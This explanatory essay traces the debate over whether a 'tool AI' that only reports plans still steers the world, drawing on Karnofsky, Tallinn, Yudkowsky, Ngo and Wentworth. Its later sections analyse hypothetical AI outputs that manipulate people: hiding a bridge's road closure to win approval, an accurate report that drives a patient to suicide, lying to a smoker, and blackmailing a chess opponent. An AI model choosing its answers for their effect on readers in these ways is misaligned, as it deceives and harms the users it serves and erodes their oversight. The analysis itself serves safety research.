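# Does an AI that only gives answers and plans still steer the world?

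## What was the tool AI proposal, and what did its critics say in 2012?

Tool AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence. The system works out which action would best meet a person's request and reports it, and people decide whether to take it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea in 2011 and 2012 as a safer option than an agent, a system that carries out the actions it selects. Critics have raised several objections. One that has proved hard to settle is that people act on what they read, so the choice of which plan to show them already affects what happens.

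Karnofsky's usual example was Google Maps. A driver enters a destination, and the software scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings and ask again, or ignore it. The routes the software could have shown are its candidates, and the criterion it uses to rank them is its scoring rule, which programmers may write or a system may learn from data. A car that drove itself along the top-ranked route would be an agent. An oracle is a system that only outputs answers to questions. People often count a tool AI that reports plans as an oracle, though Karnofsky came to resist the label. Steering means making some outcomes more likely, intentionally or not, than they would be if the answer had been given without selecting among candidates.

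### How the proposal took shape

The tool AI proposal came out of a dispute about a charity, the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected that someone would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It thought an AGI would probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and would reshape the world to increase that number. It also thought humans would be unable to stop the AGI. The institute therefore wanted a theory of how to make the utility function "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

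On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky discussed this by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. They later published the call with about six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky asked why the machine had to act at all. He argued that if a computer could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers could have it just report the calculation. Tallinn's first worry was that a powerful enough system might take over physical resources to work out its answer, in the extreme case turning the whole planet into computing hardware.

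Three days later Karnofsky sketched a two-line program. A person supplies some data and a hypothetical action, and the program predicts what would follow and prints the prediction. It doesn't compare actions. On 15 May he described something more like Google Maps, where the user states a goal, gets instructions with visual aids for seeing where they lead, and can add constraints and ask again. This was a bigger change than either man remarked on at the time, because the software now finds the action instead of the person having to think of it first.

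### The pseudocode

Later critics quote the version in an email of 18 May, in which Karnofsky and Tallinn were already calling the imagined system the "Google Maps AGI":

1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`: the program reads the request and builds from it a function that can give any outcome a number. Karnofsky asked only for a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions`: it goes through the candidate actions one at a time. The list is fixed, and far too long for a human to work through.
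3. `prediction_function($action,$data)`: for each action it predicts the outcome, from a fixed body of data. Karnofsky pictured the human method of prediction running on much better hardware, and he thought this was the only part that had to exceed what people and computers could already do.
4. `utility_function($action_outcome)`: the function built at the start turns the predicted outcome into a number.
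5. `if ($utility > $leading_utility)`: when that number beats the best so far, the program stores this action as the leader and drops the old one.
6. `report($leading_action)`: once the list is finished, the program displays the leader, broken into its component parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

The program has a set of possible actions *A*, data *D*, a prediction function *f* and a utility function *U*. It finds the action *a* in *A* for which *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) is highest and tells the user about it. For example, if a driver wants the quickest way to an airport and the predicted times for three routes are 42, 35 and 51 minutes, the program compares the routes one at a time, keeps the quickest so far, and tells the driver about the 35-minute route.

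The program selects an action inside the loop, by comparing each action with the best one found so far. The `report` step then gives the selected action to the user. If only that step were replaced with an instruction to execute the action, the program would become an agent, but it would still select the same action.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function. He argued that any system able to predict the consequences of arbitrary actions would need a full oracle inside it, so the term "prediction function" could hide every difficulty of AGI. Karnofsky replied that a computer weighing several actions must be able to estimate the results of each without performing it, as people do all the time, and that he could not see how evaluating a formula would interfere with the world. That is a fair answer if the function really is a formula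 applied to fixed data, but Tallinn doubted that anyone could show this for a system that was, by definition, a general intelligence.

The same function has another gap that is more relevant to steering. A reader commenting under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of part of Karnofsky's later essay, asked what exactly the function predicts. It could predict what would happen if humans carried out the action, or what would happen if the program output the action. The two outcomes can differ, because people may refuse a plan, misread it or panic at it. Ranking candidates by the first prediction is scoring the plan, while ranking them by the second, which includes people's reactions to seeing the plan, is scoring the showing. Karnofsky did not say which he meant, though the comparison with Google Maps suggests the plan.

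Tallinn came close to this point on 24 June, the last day of the exchange. He summarized Karnofsky's position as resting on three assumptions: the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, nobody would use it to build an AGI of another class, and it would have no side effects, such as "manipulative answers". He put the chance that all three would hold at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his view but was close enough for their purposes, and they published the exchange without discussing manipulation again.

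### Karnofsky's case in 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the discussion site Less Wrong on 11 May, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought that releasing an AGI to maximize even a carefully checked "Friendly" utility function had a more than 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. He also objected that the institute had neglected a safer option.

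As Karnofsky described it, a tool follows two instructions. It calculates which action would maximize some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*, and then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky believed they could do so with nearly all existing software. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence itself works by considering several actions and scoring them before taking any.

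From this he concluded that it was a category error to speak of a tool as "wanting" something, and that Google Maps has "no reason to try to 'trick' me". He allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one at the top, but he saw no reason to expect deception in how it displayed the results.

He used the same reasoning to distinguish a tool from an oracle. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as "a form of Oracle". He separated the two a year later because the discussions of oracles he had come across assumed a system with goals. In some, the oracle was an unfriendly AI with its own utility function, confined to a box and forced to answer. In others, it had a carefully designed utility function that left it "wishing" to answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard to construct as Friendliness. The tool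 he had in mind would follow instructions to score options and display the results, without being confined or wanting to help.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Judged by its output, Karnofsky's tool is an oracle, and it differs only in how he supposed the output is produced. His argument that the tool wouldn't trick its users depends on that supposition and addresses only motive. A program with no motives still ranks one action first, and if people usually take the top-ranked action, then *P* considerably influences what they do.

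Karnofsky also answered two objections he had heard in conversation. Some people feared that a tool would gather data in dangerous ways to score its options more accurately. He replied that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more, with reasons, as it would recommend anything else. Others said people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought this called for security measures to stop them, and that builders in such a hurry would ignore a theory of Friendliness even if they had one.

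Tallinn had already raised this last objection in 2011, arguing that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by putting questions to it in a loop and carrying out the answers. Karnofsky had conceded that this was probably true. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay on gwern.net, argues at length on economic grounds that having a person approve each step slows the process down, so those who remove the person will outcompete those who do not. This may all be right, but it is a prediction that people will turn tools into agents, and it is compatible with Karnofsky's claim that the tool would be safe if they didn't. The steering objection, by contrast, concerns a tool that nobody has turned into an agent.

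### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered on 12 June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky 2012). He called the design a "planning Oracle" and allowed that it might turn out to be the best one. Much of his reply defends the institute. He argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent. He also argued that the idea was not so obvious that the institute was negligent in failing to discuss it, since most software, such as the controller that adjusts a car's fuel mix, acts without suggesting anything. His argument that bears on steering is that the short description of a tool leaves out a lot.

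Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in the pseudocode, a term of art for parts whose workings nobody has yet explained. They are the grasp of what the user wants, the model of the world that yields predictions, the planner that generates actions, and the function that explains the chosen action to the user. Karnofsky had assigned the first to human-quality understanding and the second to human-quality prediction on better hardware. He had said much less about the other two, and Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest there.

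Karnofsky's planning loop checks every possible action, which no real program could do for a sizable problem. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how far a real search falls short of this. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves does to a cube and how long the sequence is. But by his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Even then, nobody could compute the shortest solution for every position. Being able to score every candidate perfectly is therefore not enough to find the best one. A planner for open-ended problems would return, at best, a good answer that reflects both its utility function and the kinds of plans its search method generates easily. The search limits which plans get scored, so a plan it never generates cannot reach the user, however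 well it would have scored.

The explanation step is harder still, because the selection in it is easy to miss. Yudkowsky argued that a programmer would have to turn "show the user the plan" into something like instructions to model the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs will match the universe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. This step therefore has its own candidates and its own scoring rule, which depends on what the user would come to believe. He sketched ways such rules could go wrong, including a report that "cures" a disease by driving the patient to suicide, and he noted that people could not verify some answers, such as a protein design, for themselves.

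This is why he calls the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English". The instruction describes what the designers hope for, but it does not give the program the criterion it needs, which must be defined over some combination of the screen, the people looking at it and the rest of the world.

Karnofsky tried to be more exact in the comments, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of a general agent, as a test case. A program would compute AIXI's best policy and print it in readable form, using a fixed algorithm with no utility function. It would also answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable, carry the policy out by other means, and repeat this until they trusted it.

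Yudkowsky answered that AIXI would not work. Its predictions come from a sum over an enormous range of programs, and nobody would know what the representations inside them referred to. A fixed printing algorithm might be possible for some other design, but "this would at the least be hard". He also pointed out that any description of effects has to leave most of them out. Suppose one of two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection. A system that does not register that people value music may never list the loss, and no system could finish listing every effect. Someone or something has to decide which consequences are worth mentioning, and that decision depends on what people care about.

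Karnofsky did not change his mind on the main point, and his answer has some force. Google Maps does not reason as its users do, and they would learn nothing from a dump of its calculations, but the route map lets them see what it proposes and roughly why. He said developers had solved this sort of problem many times, and he saw no reason AGI should be an exception. Yudkowsky replied that route planning was a poor guide to anything as complex as a mind. He cited the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good interfaces for understanding those recommendations, but neither he nor Yudkowsky produced evidence about the case.

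Yudkowsky shows that the proposal left unspecified the details that would decide whether it was safe. Despite the tone of his reply, he does not show that every specification would fail, and he said he was not claiming that any particular failure was certain. He wrote that anyone choosing this design ought to understand technically what routing plans through a human accomplishes. But he admitted that he had thought a lot about what is gained, and how much, when a person "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, and had not "made too much progress on saying it precisely".

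In 2011 Karnofsky thought the danger of a tool AI came mainly from its user. He called the tool enormously dangerous because it would help people get whatever they wanted, but he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from others. He often pictured that user as the builder. Neither the 2011 exchange, the 2012 essay, nor Yudkowsky's reply contains a proposal to let only a system's designers use it. The idea fits Karnofsky's view, since choosing who uses the tool is one way to address the danger he saw. It looks less promising on Yudkowsky's view, because the planner and the explanation would work the same way for any user, and the designers would still be approving suggestions.

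## How can choosing an answer steer the world?

A tool AI can affect the world only through the people who read its reports, so to find out whether it steers anything, we have to follow a report from the program to the outcome. The scoring rule picks which of the candidate answers to show, and the reader decides whether to act on it, which affects what happens next. For example, if a driver takes the route Google Maps shows instead of another, there is one more car on the first road and one fewer on the second.

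Let *q*(*a*) be the chance that the program shows candidate *a*, *r*(*a*) the chance that the reader carries it out after seeing it, and *p*(*a*) the chance that carrying it out leads to a particular outcome, such as a traffic jam in a village. Leaving out jams that would happen anyway, the chance of a jam is *q*(*a*) × *r*(*a*) × *p*(*a*), added up over all the candidates. The scoring rule determines *q*, the reader determines *r*, and *p* depends on the roads. An agent is the case where *r* is 1 for every candidate, because it carries out whatever it chooses.

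People who say that a tool AI steers the world may mean any of three things, some of which should worry us much more than others.

One claim is that any answer has effects. This is true but trivial, since it also applies to a misprinted railway timetable or a program that picks its answers at random. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world", but that part of his argument alone doesn't count against tool AI in particular.

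When a program selects an answer by score, it makes some effects more likely than if it had shown a candidate at random. This requires that the scoring rule prefers some candidates, that the reader sometimes acts on the answer, and that the candidates lead to different effects. Plenty of useful software meets these conditions, and people don't mind because the favoured effect is the one the user requested. For example, a driver who asks for the quickest route wants the software to make an early arrival more likely.

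The troubling claim is that selection also favours effects nobody asked for. Suppose the quickest routes run past a school more often than the slow ones do. The software then sends traffic past the school, though schools are in neither the request nor the scoring rule. The steering is hidden only in cases like this, where the driver has no reason to notice the effect. Unrequested effects need not be bad (quick routes may also burn less fuel), so a critic of tool AI has to show that some of them are both bad and large.

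### A worked example

The hidden part can be large. Suppose a company asks a tool AI for a plan to reorganise its warehouses, and the program finds 1,000 plans that would work. Fifty of them would leave the staff unable to run the warehouses without asking the system for more plans. The company wants speed and has said nothing about this kind of dependence, so the program ranks all 1,000 plans by speed and shows the top ten. Six of those ten are among the fifty. This could happen because training staff to run a new warehouse takes months, so a plan that skips the training finishes sooner.

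Information theory measures selection in bits. Each bit cuts a set of options in half, so *n* bits narrow it to one option in 2ⁿ. Keeping ten plans out of 1,000 is a selection of 1 in 100, or about 6.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is roughly 100. Showing only the top plan, as Karnofsky's pseudocode does, would be a selection of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Suppose the company carries out 90 percent of the plans it sees. A plan drawn at random from all 1,000 then leads to dependence 4.5 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.9), and one drawn at random from the top ten does so 54 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9). Now suppose the company checks each plan first, and rejects 80 percent of the plans that would leave it dependent and none of the harmless ones.

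| | Random plan from all 1,000 | Random plan from the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that create dependence | 5% | 60% |
| Dependence results, with no check | 4.5% | 54% |
| Dependence results, with the check | 0.9% | 10.8% |

The ranking makes dependence twelve times as likely with or without the check, because the check multiplies both probabilities by 0.2. The check still helps a lot, since it cuts the company's chance of dependence from 54 to 10.8 percent. A defender of tool AI who cites that drop is right, and so is a critic who cites the twelvefold increase.

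These figures assume that a company that rejects a plan does nothing. If it instead keeps drawing from the same list until a plan passes, and the check errs independently each time, dependence results about 21 percent of the time from the top ten and still about 0.9 percent of the time from the full thousand. The ratio between the two has grown to 22 because almost half of the draws from the top ten fail the check, and each new draw is another chance for a bad plan to pass.

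The tilt comes from a correlation between what the program scores and something nobody mentioned, not from the amount of selection alone. If speed had nothing to do with dependence, on average 5 percent of the plans in the top ten would create dependence, the same share as in the full list, and the 6.6 bits of selection would not change the risk.

The program in the example doesn't need to represent dependence or have it as a goal. So Karnofsky's remark that Google Maps has no reason to trick anyone doesn't settle the matter. The example is also less damning than it may look for the same reason, since a human consultant who ranked the same plans by speed would hand over the same ten. Advice has always involved hidden steering of this sort. A tool AI differs from the consultant in how many plans it can score, and perhaps in how well its clients can judge what it gives them.

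The comparison with a random plan is also limited because, without the tool AI, the company would use whatever plan its managers thought of, and that plan might tie it to some other supplier. The twelvefold figure measures what the ranking contributes, but not whether the company was better off using the tool AI.

Selection also has no effect unless the answer affects what people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. In a discussion of this proposal, one commenter said that people would probably be fine if some random process connected an oracle's answers to what happens in the world. Suppose the warehouse managers ignored the screen, drew a plan from a hat containing all 1,000, and carried out 90 percent of what they drew. Dependence would result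 4.5 percent of the time, whether the program ranked the plans by speed, cost or malice. The random draw would protect the managers from the program's influence only by making its answer useless. However, the commenter added that many people want to use an oracle in very obvious ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then putting that code into it.

### The stronger claim: danger in the search

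In the warehouse example, the trouble arises only because speed and dependence happen to go together. Yudkowsky has defended the much stronger claim that, for sufficiently powerful plans, the danger comes from the search that finds them, and it matters little who carries them out.

Yudkowsky argued for this in a September 2021 text conversation with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher. Ngo thought people might build systems that understood the world far better than humans do but were much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He asked about a system that could make better plans than any human but only wrote them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied, "By what criterion is it selecting the plans that humans look at?" He saw no obvious difference in safety between letting a superintelligence that designs nanomachines send DNA sequences straight to a protein laboratory and having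 people read the sequences and retype them into an email.

Ngo suggested that a planner might produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without choosing its outputs to bring about some result. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to some outcome, whatever produced it. He had earlier suggested imagining a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or wishes, but its outputs would be at least as dangerous as those of an AI that wanted paperclips, because some of the actions that lead to the most paperclips would also kill people, regardless of what produced them.

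Then Ngo drew the distinction on which much of the later argument depends. Imagine a planner that takes in a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would reach the goal from there. Describe a situation that nobody is actually in. The planner has to reason about consequences to do its job, but it isn't choosing its output in order to bring anything about. In a written summary two days later, Ngo said that such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. To be one, it would also have to use its problem-solving skill to choose its own actions, including what to say, as a means to its goals. (This is close to the difference between scoring the plan and scoring the showing.)

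Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that cares only about hypothetical situations was a coherent thing to want, and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce one, because a system can learn to plan well in hypothetical situations without caring only about them. He also thought that outputs which would kill or corrupt the operators in an imagined situation might do the same to real operators. And anyone could restore the dangerous system just by describing the actual world to the planner as its hypothetical situation. When Soares suggested that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it, Yudkowsky agreed that there was one, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from something dangerous.

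This answers only part of Ngo's point. People who want help with their warehouses will certainly describe their real ones, so limiting the planner to imaginary situations gains little in practice. But this shows only that the planner's output favours the goal in the request, which nobody disputed. To show that it also favours something else, Yudkowsky needs the planner's actual criterion to differ from the one people meant to give it. He thinks it would differ by default. Three days earlier, he had told Ngo that when people optimise very hard for one thing, they get things that correlated with it in the training context instead of the thing itself. This is the warehouse problem again, except that the correlation is now in the planner's scoring rule. The worry is reasonable, but in the conversation he mostly stated it without arguing for it, and he said he had never found a good way to teach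 the intuitions behind it.

Ngo also wondered about training a system to give only short, high-level plans, so that less could hide in the details. Yudkowsky replied that a one-line program could do this by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!" That plan is both safe and useless because finding it took no search. He asked why any better plan would be so hard to come up with that people needed an AI for it.

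Soares turned this into an argument about plans alone in notes he wrote on 12 September. Suppose someone hands over a plan for founding a start-up that would succeed virtually every time anyone tried it, whatever the competition did. To be that reliable, the plan must include ways of noticing when things go wrong and correcting for them. It therefore pushes towards its target despite resistance, whether an agent, a tool or a time machine produced it. Soares was worried that the target could be anything. A reader could be fairly confident that the plan would push hard towards some outcome, but not at all confident about which one. The argument is good for extraordinarily reliable plans, but weaker for a plan that usually works and that people will revise as they follow it.

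### Wentworth's list of cancer cures

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tries to explain a debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky by paraphrasing a conversation with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of all the plans that might cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work include acquiring resources and power, because these help with nearly anything difficult. He argues that most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan found without reference to those values is unlikely to respect them by luck. No agent has chosen anything yet, but Wentworth argues that "the hard part lives in the choosing of the plans", and an oracle asked for a cure has to choose one from the list.

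Raemon doubts that people could always recognize the unfriendly plans and decline them, and adds that they might have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. Wentworth agrees, arguing that the space of plans is exponentially large and most of it is either useless or harmful. He thinks people wrongly imagine that if they asked for 100 plans, perhaps half would be reasonable. He thinks the problem comes from the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly attribute it to the AI that makes decisions.

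In the warehouse example, 950 of the 1,000 plans were harmless, and the harm came from ranking them by speed. Wentworth claims that for a hard enough task, most of the plans that work are harmful even before anyone ranks them. If so, the harm comes from an earlier selection, which narrows all possible sequences of actions to the ones that work. If one sequence in a million works, finding it can take about 20 bits of selection, twice the 10 bits needed to pick the fastest of 1,000 plans.

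Neither man shows that most workable plans are harmful. Both reach that conclusion by counting plans, but a count predicts what a search will return only if the search is about equally likely to return any of them. Real searches favor some plans over others. As Yudkowsky argued in 2012, a planner returns the sort of plan that its search method generates easily, and a system that learned from the oncology literature would presumably generate a plan for a drug trial long before one for a coup. Raemon also admits that he can't tell whether training an oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans would make the problem better or worse.

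Later statements of the strong claim rely less on counting. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he once expected a language model with a little fine-tuning to stay safe, and that his main error was failing to restrict the question to systems with useful superhuman capabilities. He argues that an algorithm with such capabilities must have some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes, and he counts that as goal-directedness. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defines "goals" by behavior, so that a system has them, or at least appears to, when it selects outputs that competently steer the world. Karnofsky's planning loop has goals under either definition, although he would have denied that it wanted anything. The definitions make it unnecessary to settle whether the system wants anything, but they can't show that its goals differ from the user's.

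### Ngo's objection from chess

Ngo replied under Raemon's post with a list of tasks to substitute for "cure cancer": winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, because people have built programs that beat grandmasters and those programs have not sought power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. But Wentworth's argument has no step showing why curing cancer should be grouped with taking over the galaxy rather than with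 winning at chess.

One commenter answered that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system can probably solve it, whereas founding a company is hard and not at all isolated. A chess program chooses among legal moves, predicts board positions, and scores them by who wins. It can't choose to blackmail its opponent, however hard it searches, because blackmail isn't a legal move.

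This is a good reply, but a chess program is isolated in two separate ways. It contains no model of the world beyond the board, and very little in that world depends on which move it picks. The tilt appeared in the warehouse program even though it had no model of dependence, because its plans differed in how dependent they left the company. A program that knows nothing about people can't search for ways to exploit them, but its choices can still affect them lopsidedly. Another commenter suggested that a specialised system might find a cancer treatment in a domain simple enough for people to specify completely what they want. That might well rule out plans that involve coups, but patients would still receive the treatment, along with whatever side effects happened to correlate with a high score.

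Some of Raemon's readers argued that even an arbitrarily powerful system with no aim except to beat a grandmaster at chess might seize computing power to make sure of its calculations, or drug its opponent. One reader imagined it advising the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so that the grandmaster would fear the exposure of an affair and lose gracefully. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system would do tasks better, but he argued that the tasks can be done very well without one, so people can't be confident that training for a task will produce one. He was asking about the first AI able to do each task, and he hoped it would be much better, relative to humans, at science than at taking over the world.

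He also asked why the danger should begin at the level of difficulty his opponents chose, rather than at tasks half or ten times as tricky. A commenter conceded that nobody knows the exact threshold, which is the main weakness of the strong claim. Most tasks people would give a tool AI fall somewhere between playing chess, where the claim is wrong, and taking over the galaxy, where it is persuasive.

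Yudkowsky's position in 2021 left room for exceptions. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence didn't rule out a system that proved one theorem only mildly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture about whole numbers, by combining many shallow patterns without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. If a machine-readable proof could save the world, he said, he would turn to that plan at once. Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differed from predicting how proteins fold, which the AI system AlphaFold 2 already did safely. Yudkowsky called this a potential crux of their disagreement. If the two tasks posed the same kind of challenge, people could perhaps use a successor to AlphaFold to design nanotechnology just as safely. He didn't believe they did, but he wasn't sure he could explain how he knew.

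Part of the disagreement comes from what Yudkowsky wanted the plans for. He believed that the first people to build AGI would have to use it for some drastic act that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he judged every proposal by whether it could do that. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested in November 2021 that a system that only states plans would at least raise the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, since its plans would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying them out didn't realise where they led. Yudkowsky didn't think this was a significant improvement. He said that plans powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous in human hands, and that plans too weak for that would make the AI equivalent to a rock. That follows if saving the world is the only use for a plan, but a plan too weak to save the world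 could still improve a drug trial.

### Plans too large to write down

Another of Raemon's commenters objected that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a finished plan that covers every possible observation. Even a chess program can't print all its replies at the start of a game, because there are too many possible games. According to this commenter, an oracle asked for an ambitious plan can return only a few kinds of output. It can report that it found no plan or ran out of time and memory, which makes it practically useless. It can return a plan that tells people to run some other reasoning system as events unfold, and then safety depends on that system. Or it can ask for observations as they come in and return one step at a time, which people by default can't interpret. An oracle used that way is an agent with a person relaying its moves. The dependence in the warehouse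 example is a mild version of this.

The commenter admitted that a cure for cancer might not need any of this, since enormous amounts of fast trial and error might find one. Readers then argued about how much fixed instructions can achieve, again using chess. One was very confident that Magnus Carlsen would crush a beginner, even if God had written a chess book personally for the beginner. Another thought a perfect book might contain enough good new concepts to give the beginner a chance. They didn't settle the question, which directly affects how far a written plan can steer the world once its readers have to think for themselves.

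### Answers chosen for their truth

A better reply to the strong claim came from the discussion of Bengio's proposal. One commenter wrote that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. A defender of the proposal answered that this misses what is worrying about powerful agents, which select their outputs to cause certain outcomes "even if you try to prevent those outcomes". If people change how they respond, such an agent has to change its outputs to get the same outcome. An oracle chooses its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people do next, so the outcome changes when they respond differently.

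By this test, the warehouse program is not an agent. If the managers started rejecting every plan that skipped staff training, the program would still rank plans by speed, and dependence would become rarer. The program does tilt outcomes toward dependence, but it doesn't adjust its answers to preserve that tilt. People who notice the tilt can correct for it, which is not true of the agents Yudkowsky has in mind.

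Raymond D, who commented on the same proposal, thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and everything else. Bengio and his colleagues contrast a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. Raymond D pointed out that he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and it would become a player as soon as someone called its outputs moves.

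Requiring true answers also leaves more room for selection than the defender's answer suggests. If the company asks which ten of the 1,000 plans are fastest, the true answer is the list that the speed ranking produced, with the same six plans on it. An oracle scored only on truth gives that list, and the selection now comes from the question. If the company asks whether its staff could still run the warehouses after a single plan, there are only two possible answers, and choosing between them takes about one bit at most when both are equally likely. In a footnote, the defender set aside self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because people have read them, and their truth does depend on how people respond.

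## What happens when people's reactions count in the choice?

Self-fulfilling prophecies show that a program can rank predictions very differently depending on whether it considers how readers will react. Suppose a newspaper predicts that a sound bank will run out of cash by Friday, and depositors who read this withdraw their savings on Thursday. The prediction comes true only because the newspaper printed it. A program that ranked predictions by their chance of coming true would put this one near the bottom if it ignored readers' reactions and near the top if it included them.

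The designers of a tool AI face the same choice when they decide whether it should score the plan or score the showing. With *U* as the utility function, the two scores for a candidate *a* are:

- Scoring the plan: E[*U* | people carry out *a*]
- Scoring the showing: E[*U* | the program displays *a*]

E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, and the bar means "given that". If *r*(*a*) is again the chance that readers carry out *a* after seeing it, and reading it has no other effect on how well it works, then

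E[*U* | display *a*] = *r*(*a*) × E[*U* | carry out *a*] + (1 − *r*(*a*)) × E[*U* | see *a* and refuse it].

Readers worked out this distinction in the comments under *Tools versus agents* (2012), a response to Karnofsky by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. One reader pointed out that the consequences of producing a plan depend mostly on how people judge it. Another replied that a tool only has to report correctly which plans give the highest value of *P*, the quantity the user wants to maximize, so it doesn't need to account for how people will react to the report. The first reader accepted this for cases where *P* doesn't depend on how people respond to the plan. If it does, the program is choosing its output for the effects that output will have. But the first reader also warned that leaving consequences out of *P* might make it harder to specify what a good plan is.

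Their example was a request for advice on building a sturdy bridge. Suppose a town makes this request and the program has two designs. The stone bridge scores 90 but would close the main road for two years, while the steel bridge scores 70 and would close it for three months. The program could also describe the stone bridge without mentioning the closure. Any plan the town refuses scores 0.

| What the program displays | Score if the town builds it | Chance the town builds it | Score of the showing |
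|---|---|---|---|
| Stone bridge, with the closure | 90 | 0.3 | 27 |
| Steel bridge, with the closure | 70 | 0.8 | 56 |
| Stone bridge, closure left out | 90 | 0.8 | 72 |

If the program scores plans, the stone bridge wins, and the program gains nothing by leaving the closure out of the description, since both descriptions lead to the same bridge. If it scores showings and has to give full descriptions, the steel bridge wins. That may well be the better answer, because the townspeople hate the closure and their feelings now affect the ranking, even though nobody wrote them into *U*. But if the program can also choose the description, the stone bridge wins, with the closure left out of its description.

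### Accuracy, good results and happiness

The bridge example assumes *U* is already given. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky considered three goals designers might give a program for choosing what to say to someone: the accuracy of the person's resulting beliefs, the goodness of the result, and the person's happiness. Each goal can rank a harmful answer highest, even though all three sound reasonable.

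His example against accuracy came from Viliam Bur, a commenter on Less Wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that he can't, that he will soon die, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. It has predicted that he will kill himself on reading this, and he does. The report was accurate, and his death got rid of the disease at no cost. In Bur's original version, the report also predicts terrible pain, which horrifies the patient so much that he bungles the suicide and suffers the pain it predicted.

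Suppose the program is choosing between a report that the patient will die and an honest report that a certain drug will cure him. The honest report has a 70 percent chance of being right. The report of his death might have a 5 percent chance of being right if he never saw it, but the chance is close to 100 percent once he sees it, so it ranks above the honest report. The disease and the drug are the same in both cases, and the ranking changes only because the program takes his reaction into account.

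A reader objected that the answer was wrong by its own standard. If suicide counts as getting rid of the disease, the program shouldn't have told the patient that he couldn't get rid of it. The reply was that the program's designers might reward any answer that is technically correct and easy to produce, in which case the suicide doesn't affect the score. The example then counts against accuracy as a goal, because the program made a true prediction that the patient would have been much better off without, but it doesn't show the program finding a cure by any standard.

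Designers could instead score a report only by how well things turn out. This would rule out Bur's report, provided that the patient's death counts as bad, but the report would no longer have to be true. Yudkowsky worried that the program would say something false because acting on it would lead to what the program defines as a good outcome. For example, it might tell a smoker that a scan has found early signs of cancer, to get him to quit. Some people would forgive that lie, but if the definition of "good" were faulty, the program could also lie to get people to do something harmful.

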